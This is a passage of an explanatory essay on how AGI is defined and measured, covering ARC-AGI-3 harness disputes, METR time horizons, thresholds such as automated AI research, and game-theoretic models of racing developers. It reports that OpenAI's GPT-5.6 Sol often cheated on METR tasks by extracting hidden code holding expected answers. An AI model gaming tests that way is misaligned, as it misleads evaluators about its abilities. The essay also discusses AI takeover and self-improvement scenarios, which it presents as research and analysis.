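Under the contract of October 2025, Brockman could hardly have left that reporter's question open. A yes would have triggered the panel's review and put Microsoft's payments at risk. By September he could offer a personal impression without those consequences. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which is a fair description of the briefing. But the amendment also removed a reason to exaggerate, because a declaration no longer frees OpenAI from any payments. Both men may be right about Astra, but neither is a disinterested judge, because OpenAI still has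 a company's ordinary interest in praising its product and Nvidia sells the chips that such products run on.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, checked Astra against the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. It found that none was generally accepted and that many had not been run on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests need a robot, such as the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

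The direct evidence therefore consisted mostly of benchmark scores, most of them from OpenAI. These scores were also uneven across tasks. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate an ordinary computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether it can complete jobs by typing commands.

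Five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication, according to a Fortune comparison of archived copies described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell by almost ten points. These may all have been honest corrections, but they show how much an outsider has to take on trust when the developer both runs the tests and edits the published results.

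The AGI Society raised the further difficulty that any claim of AGI has to be about a particular system. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. If the proof holds up, it is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it cannot count as Astra's own achievement.

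### One model, two scores

The most important independent evidence came from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player must explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a series of moves. In the spring the leading models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. On the day Astra launched, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

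The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score on the Standard harness. The best run also cost less with the adapter, at about $19,000 against $26,000 with the Standard harness.

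OpenAI had already objected to the shared harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and sells them with both settings on.

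This is a strong argument. The people who played the games for comparison remembered their plans between moves, so it is hard to call a test equal if it makes the model forget. But ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because everyone faces the same conditions, outsiders can read the notes, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter, by contrast, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Like the dispute over the notebook, this disagreement is about whether memory supplied by software is part of the system, and running the games again cannot resolve it.

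Human performance is just as hard to define. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of the games. But the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score only 48 per cent. If that is roughly right, Astra beat the average person even on the Standard harness. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is more impressive than it sounds, because the baseline is the median among only people who finished the level.

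Suppose Alder and Birch had agreed to pause once any model scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, Astra would have triggered the pause with one harness but not with the other, so an agreement that named the benchmark but not the harness would not have settled whether to pause.

ARC Prize itself did not call Astra AGI. When it introduced the games, it warned that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the outside world mostly lacks. One of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The reasoning is sound, because a system that cannot learn games people learn easily lacks something people have, but learning them closes only one known gap and others may remain. ARC Prize published this limit before any system came near a perfect score, so it was not changing its standard in response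 to the result, as designers who keep writing new tests can appear to do.

Results over the following weeks further weakened the case for treating a perfect score as AGI. By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. If saturating this test counts as AGI, three companies reached it within about ten weeks of one another. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, though its 99.95 for Astra is consistent with use of the adapter.

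### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, long before Astra, that AGI had already arrived. Their essay in the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, based this claim on the generality of language models. Earlier AI programs each did one thing, whereas a language model could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the 1940s machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and awkward, and every later computer surpassed it, but it was already a general-purpose computer. On this view, GPT-4 was already an AGI, and Astra is a much better one.

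Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued, in a comment in Nature in early 2026, that current AI already has human-level intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. Much of their argument is against requirements that people do not meet either, since no human is free of error or competent in every field. They also argue that an intelligent creature need not have a mind built like ours. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors see no good reason to treat machines differently.

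The greatest strength of this position is that it keeps the same standard after a system meets it. It also explains why no one can point to a dramatic day when AGI arrived, since the step from narrow to general came first and everything since has been improvement. But it sits awkwardly with the idea of a race. If GPT-4 was AGI, then several competitors reached AGI years ago and kept going, so whatever they hope to win must require a higher level of ability. The claim may be true and still be of very little use to a government or rival firm trying to predict what comes next.

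### What the sceptics say is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed Huang's statement. He has argued for years that language models invent facts, lack a stable picture of how the world works and fail unpredictably on problems unlike those they have seen. Ben Goertzel, writing in 2023 about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, argued that weaknesses of this kind came from the models' basic design and that gradual improvement was not a practical route to human-level AI. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is evidence against the stronger forms of both views, since critics had expected such systems to struggle most with learning new rules from a little experience.

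The sceptics have a stronger case on reliability. An employer needs to know whether a system will finish an ordinary job without supervision, and Astra's score of 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench means it failed to complete about 42 per cent of the tasks. Chen and his co-authors could answer, correctly, that people fail too, but an individual employee's failures are usually easier to anticipate.

Marcus has also written down what would count against him, which few participants in this argument do. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used a list of ten tasks to make a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The AGI Society reports that they treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and that Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang.

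Seven of the tasks are things that some competent person does for work or pleasure:

- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- answer questions about the characters and plot of a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
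- produce more than 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

There is a good case that Astra has completed the video game task, and some case that it has completed the proof task. But the pass mark is eight, so a system that completed all seven ordinary tasks would still need one of the prizes, and hardly any human could pass. *Levels of AGI* defines a Competent system as one that equals the median skilled adult, and by that standard the test requires far more than human-level AI. A system that fell short of eight might therefore be human-level by most other definitions, and Marcus's case against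 Huang would be stronger if he relied only on the seven ordinary tasks. The prizes also bring back the problem of who decides, because people have to judge whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer and may well disagree, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

### Auditing a definition

People can accept every score and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, as Alder and Birch do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) expects this to continue because the competing definitions measure different things and reflect different views about what is worth valuing in a mind. Aguilera Briones proposes judging the definitions themselves. A user rates each one on five criteria for its fitness to settle public disputes, then audits the institutions behind it by asking who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system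 meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

Aguilera Briones applied the method to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on what the definition counted as an achievement.

| What the definition counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| performance on tasks | yes |
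| place in a scheme of capabilities | no |
| a profile of scores on psychological tests | no |
| efficiency at learning new skills | no |
| replacement of human labour | undecided without evidence about jobs |
| nothing, because AGI is not a useful category | no verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and calls the result a demonstration that others still have to validate. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning efficiency is the most outdated, because it relied on a competition whose best entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test on which ARC Prize now lists Astra at 95 per cent. ARC Prize, which also defines AGI by learning efficiency, still declines to call Astra AGI.

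The audit has held up better than the verdicts. Applying it to September's claims would show that OpenAI wrote the most-quoted definition, sells the system, supplied most of the scores and is not accountable to any certifier. ARC Prize looks much better on verification, because it tested the system itself and published the unflattering score alongside the flattering one, but its opinion is not binding. The verifier with a contractual role was the panel of October 2025, and the companies seem to have abolished it before there was a claim for it to verify.

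Aguilera Briones is especially concerned with countries that import AI. If such a country passed a law requiring a licence for "AGI" without defining it, a foreign supplier could in effect decide whether the law applied to its own product. The paper uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean a public institution's ability to contest an imported definition, certify systems against it and revise it.

No developer appears to have formally declared AGI since October 2026, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a claim. In an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposes a different kind of threshold, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass successive levels of capability. It thinks the most promising basis for those levels is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity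 measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. At a perplexity of eight, the model is on average as uncertain about the next item as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

A laboratory can calculate perplexity in an afternoon without anyone having to define intelligence. But the figures are comparable only if every developer scores the same text in the same way, and that text would need the same secrecy and independent oversight as any other test.

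## Thresholds defined by effects on the world

OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, involves no comparison between AI and people. Other writers also drop that comparison, but they do so because they care about changes in the world, such as mass unemployment or a sudden jump in the speed of research. They would rather define the threshold by such a change than argue over which humans a system has to match.

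### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and the weapon affected the war almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and its effects to be slow.

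Thresholds defined by effects start from the difference between what an AI system can do and what happens as a result. The test in OpenAI's Charter, whether AI outperforms people at work, depends on more than the system it seems to describe. For example, whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If they refuse, it cannot do the job, however capable it is, so no laboratory test of the system alone could determine whether it outperforms the researcher.

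Much else has to change before an ability has a large effect. Companies must turn the model into useful products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and legislators may have to change the law. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, two in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval, AI that finished the laboratory work in an afternoon would still leave an eight-year wait. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted. Workers also move to tasks that machines cannot yet do.

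Narayanan and Kapoor treat the danger of losing control similarly. They define capability as the capacity to solve a given task and power as the ability to change the environment, and they hold that people decide how much power a system gets. They expect businesses to have good reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. So they see no level of capability at which people must lose control.

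If all this is right, an announcement of AGI gives nobody a reason to act, and a lead of a few months matters little when adoption takes decades. The premises give good reason to expect slow effects across a whole economy, but they do not rule out every sudden effect, because the historical examples are all technologies that had to enter millions of homes and workplaces. Competitors in a hurry also may not withhold power from AI, even though they can.

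### Effects that need only one adopter

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, debated this gap with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* a month before the essay appeared. She agreed that AI would take a long time to reach every job, because the most cautious employers and regulators set that pace. But the first explosive consequence has to happen in only one place, and a developer that automates its own laboratory needs no customers or retrained workforce. She feared that AI companies would use their systems almost entirely to speed up their own research, and that outsiders would notice little until late.

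AI could improve steadily and still speed up research abruptly, with most of the effect coming at the end. If AI does a share f of the research in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Automating the first half doubles the speed, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent, which raises it from 50 times the original pace to 100.

In practice something other than human labour would set the limit before then. Narayanan and Kapoor mention computing power, cost, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. The best recent evidence on such limits comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its investigators saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.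 But the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted this analysis. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the evidence is.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They accept that it might produce some discontinuities, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse. That is a good reason to stop watching for AGI, but by their own account self-improvement may be another threshold worth watching for.

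Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if outsiders could look inside the companies and found AI systems leading teams and moving large sums of money. METR's findings fall short of Cotra's scenario. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but human researchers still controlled the work.

### Naming the change

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks "AGI" was a useful term while the technology was far away, because it pointed in a general direction and the details did not yet matter. She thinks the term now misleads people because today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. In a 2026 essay, she advises anyone who expects AI to bring a phase change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. The table adds transformative AI to her four examples.

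| Milestone | Expected change | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI improves itself faster and faster | A developer's research continues without human researchers |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job loss | AI learns new kinds of work as readily as people do |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI no longer needs people | AI could maintain and copy itself if everyone died |
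| AI with consciousness or moral status | People would owe it consideration | No agreed test |
| Transformative AI | A new industrial revolution | The world economy grows about ten times as fast |

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises is that people will move to work that machines cannot yet do. This premise would fail if machines learned the new work as quickly as people did. Birch defines AGI as AI that can learn an unfamiliar office job as fast as a capable adult, which is close to the point at which the premise would fail.

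Cotra, who now works at METR, described the self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it would have to repair power lines and the buildings that house its chips, and later mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch new chips and build power stations.

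To meet this threshold, AI must do the work needed to sustain itself, not just be able to. If people still build the power stations because nobody has given that job to robots, the AI population may not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage because it gives her and Narayanan and Kapoor something definite to disagree about. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, while they expect adoption to take decades. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She warns that AI could take over while it still depended on people for physical work, so this milestone could come too late to serve as an alarm.

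Automating AI research has a clear end point, but much of the effect would come before it is reached. METR (2026) raised this problem in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. AI that can do all AI research might still be bad at other digital tasks, such as accounting, and Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes it from AI that can do every digital task.

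Definitions of transformative AI are based on history or economic growth. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy used the term in 2016 for AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 Cotra defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. An increase in growth from 3 to 30 per cent a year would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

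The condition about profitable use keeps slow adoption from affecting whether a system qualifies, but it also means that ordinary growth figures cannot show whether one does. Without the condition, everyone has to wait for those figures to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will bring even 10 per cent growth, because the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. Toner has the opposite worry, because she understands that some of the people who have studied the question the most expect huge transformations that economic statistics may not reveal.

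### Passing through the human level

Bostrom had another reason for not treating human-level AI as an end point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared AI progress to a train that was unlikely to stop, or even slow down, at the human station. Skull size and the speed of nerve cells limit human brains but not machines. Gubrud had reached much the same conclusion in 1997.

Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

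rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Nick Bostrom used "crossover" for the point beyond which the system itself supplies most of that effort. After crossover, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

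The argument is convincing about where progress could end but less convincing about how fast it would get there. Recalcitrance might well rise around the human level, because today's models learn so much from human writing and training works best where a computer can check the answer. Jagged profiles also complicate the image of the train, because AI passes people in different abilities at different times. Crossover is closer to Toner's milestone of automated research than to any comparison with people, and a developer could reach it while human researchers are still at work.

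### A measure without a threshold

If progress doesn't pause at the human level, it makes sense to measure how far AI has come without setting an endpoint. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, proposes measuring a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes.

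METR's test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and calculates the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no successful attempts, it relies on expert estimates. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) explains in a note on its methods. The formula can be written as

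p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 per cent horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. These give a β of about 0.595, and the curve then predicts success on 91 per cent of attempts at a fifteen-minute task, 66 per cent at a four-hour task and 40 per cent at a 24-hour task. Because the decline is smooth, setting a threshold requires choosing both a task length and a success rate. At 99 per cent, the formula gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, though that figure should not be taken literally. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more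 tasks.

A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day and a half of anyone's job. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and the times reflect how long they would take a new hire or contractor who does not know the project. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within the suite, success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

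The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Only 31 tasks in the expanded suite take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and none takes more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. The horizon would also have been lower, at about nine hours, if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, because those few failures flatten the fitted curve and move its midpoint towards longer tasks.

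In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

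The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

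METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests, but they concern judgement, which full automation of research would require.

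Records of real work also support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He is right that benchmark horizons and ability at work should not be treated as the same quantity. But the agents' success rate on those tasks had doubled since March, so the gap between the two is not evidence that progress has stopped.

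### What an outsider can see

Rivals and governments need milestones they can observe. Growth and employment figures are public, but they are published after the event, and economists would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else. A self-sufficient AI population would need robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which would be hard to hide. The exact moment of self-sufficiency would still be unclear, because nobody can test it by removing all the humans. Cotra expects a period when people still do a few tasks and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

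Automated AI research is easier to define than AGI but harder to observe. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for AGI, but automated research takes place inside the company, often with models the public has never seen. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them partly by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster.

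Even with access, a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

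OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. This would help outsiders if someone could check the figures. Alder and Birch could rewrite their pledge to start the pause when AI does 90 per cent of either firm's research. They would no longer have to agree on what AGI means, but each would have to show inspectors its research records, the information a competitor would most like to see.

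## Mathematical models of a race between developers

Even if Alder and Birch agreed on a trigger and let inspectors in, each would still need a reason to keep the pledge. Researchers usually study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model leaves out nearly everything about real firms and states and keeps a few quantities, so it is easy to see how changing one of them changes the conclusion.

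### Trading safety for speed

In the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

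Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when

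s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, because a disaster would destroy its prize too. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore give its choice as s = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 and reduces the probability to 0.4. When the lead is 0.1, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.1, which would be worth just under 0.1 to it, or stay behind and get half of 0.2, which is 0.1. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.4, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up and staying behind only 0.2, so the leader would have to lower its safety level again.

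This can happen even when the teams do not hate each other. At e = 0.5, each team thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own and far better than a disaster, yet a lead of 0.1 still results in disaster four times out of five. If enmity fell to e = 0.25, the same lead would allow a higher safety level of 0.4. Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

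### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors then let capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. At μ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At μ = 6, that difference is six times as large. The table shows the probabilities of disaster that their formulas give when e = 0.5.

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
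|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. The average gap between them is μ ÷ (n + 1) for n teams, so at μ = 1 it is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is in the middle row at μ = 6, where each team knows only its own capability. A team in that position cuts corners on safety when its capability is low, but such a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

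Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. Their formulas support a weaker claim. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when each team knows its own or everyone's are public. But at μ = 1, it is safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. They acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper.

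Their result on information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-country version. If k₁ and k₂ are the countries' scores, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) ÷ (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the race's "decisiveness". With a score 0.1 higher than its rival's, a country wins about 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 99 per cent at m = 50.

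Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are published, some countries learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and abandon safety in order to win. The first effect is stronger except when decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology refines an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. On that reasoning, publishing capabilities would be riskier if human-level AI only requires larger versions of today's models than if it requires a discovery.

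*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise its result, a larger lead raises the risk when enmity between the states is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

### RAND's choice between restraint and acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), replaces the sliding scale of safety with a single choice. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B, which includes any gains from adopting the winner's technology. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

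Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the more cautious country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. The table gives one country's expected payoff, with figures for A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3.

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B = 70 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 58 − c |
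| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 82 − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 70 − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country should do the same, because it will pay c in any case and 70 − c is better than 58 − c. If the rival holds back, accelerating pays only when 82 − c is more than 70. In general, it pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Here the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. When c is below 12, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. With c = 5, both accelerate and get 65 each, though they would each get 70 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950.

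When c is above 12, the countries are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 12 ÷ c. With c = 20 it has to be at least 60 per cent sure, and with c = 13 about 92 per cent. An agreement to hold back therefore has a weak basis if the danger is only just large enough to make restraint possible.

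Raising the value of second place from 40 to 90 lowers the dividing value of c from 12 to 2. A cost of 5, which would have produced a prisoner's dilemma before, now leaves mutual restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the cost of AGI and the first-mover advantage. This overstates how high the cost must be for restraint to be stable, because the formula multiplies the advantage, A − B, by 0.5 − x, which is always less than one half. With B = 40, the advantage is 60, but any cost above 12 makes mutual restraint stable.

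### When the countries choose more than once

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect an interim return, such as income from ordinary AI products, and play again. Suppose first that each country must stick to one course until AGI arrives. If C is the interim return when both hold back and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone, mutual restraint is stable when

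C − F > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With B = 40 again, c = 5 and p = 0.9, the right side is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78, so holding back would have to earn at least that much more per round than accelerating alone. This condition is hard to meet in an industry where newer models attract customers, though it could be met if hasty releases caused accidents and a public backlash.

Countries that can retaliate have a better chance. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition for restraint reduces to

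c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

At p = 0.9 the dividing value falls from 12 to 1.2. A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage for only one round, and AGI will probably not arrive in that round.

Interim returns can reverse this result. Suppose that in each round, each country gets a return of 2 if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. With c = 5 and p = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 88 and breaking it is worth 94.1. Repetition therefore helps only if holding back brings reasonably good returns in the meantime. Its effect also depends on how quickly a country discovers that its rival has cheated, because the cheater keeps its advantage until then.

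### What changes when nothing arrives

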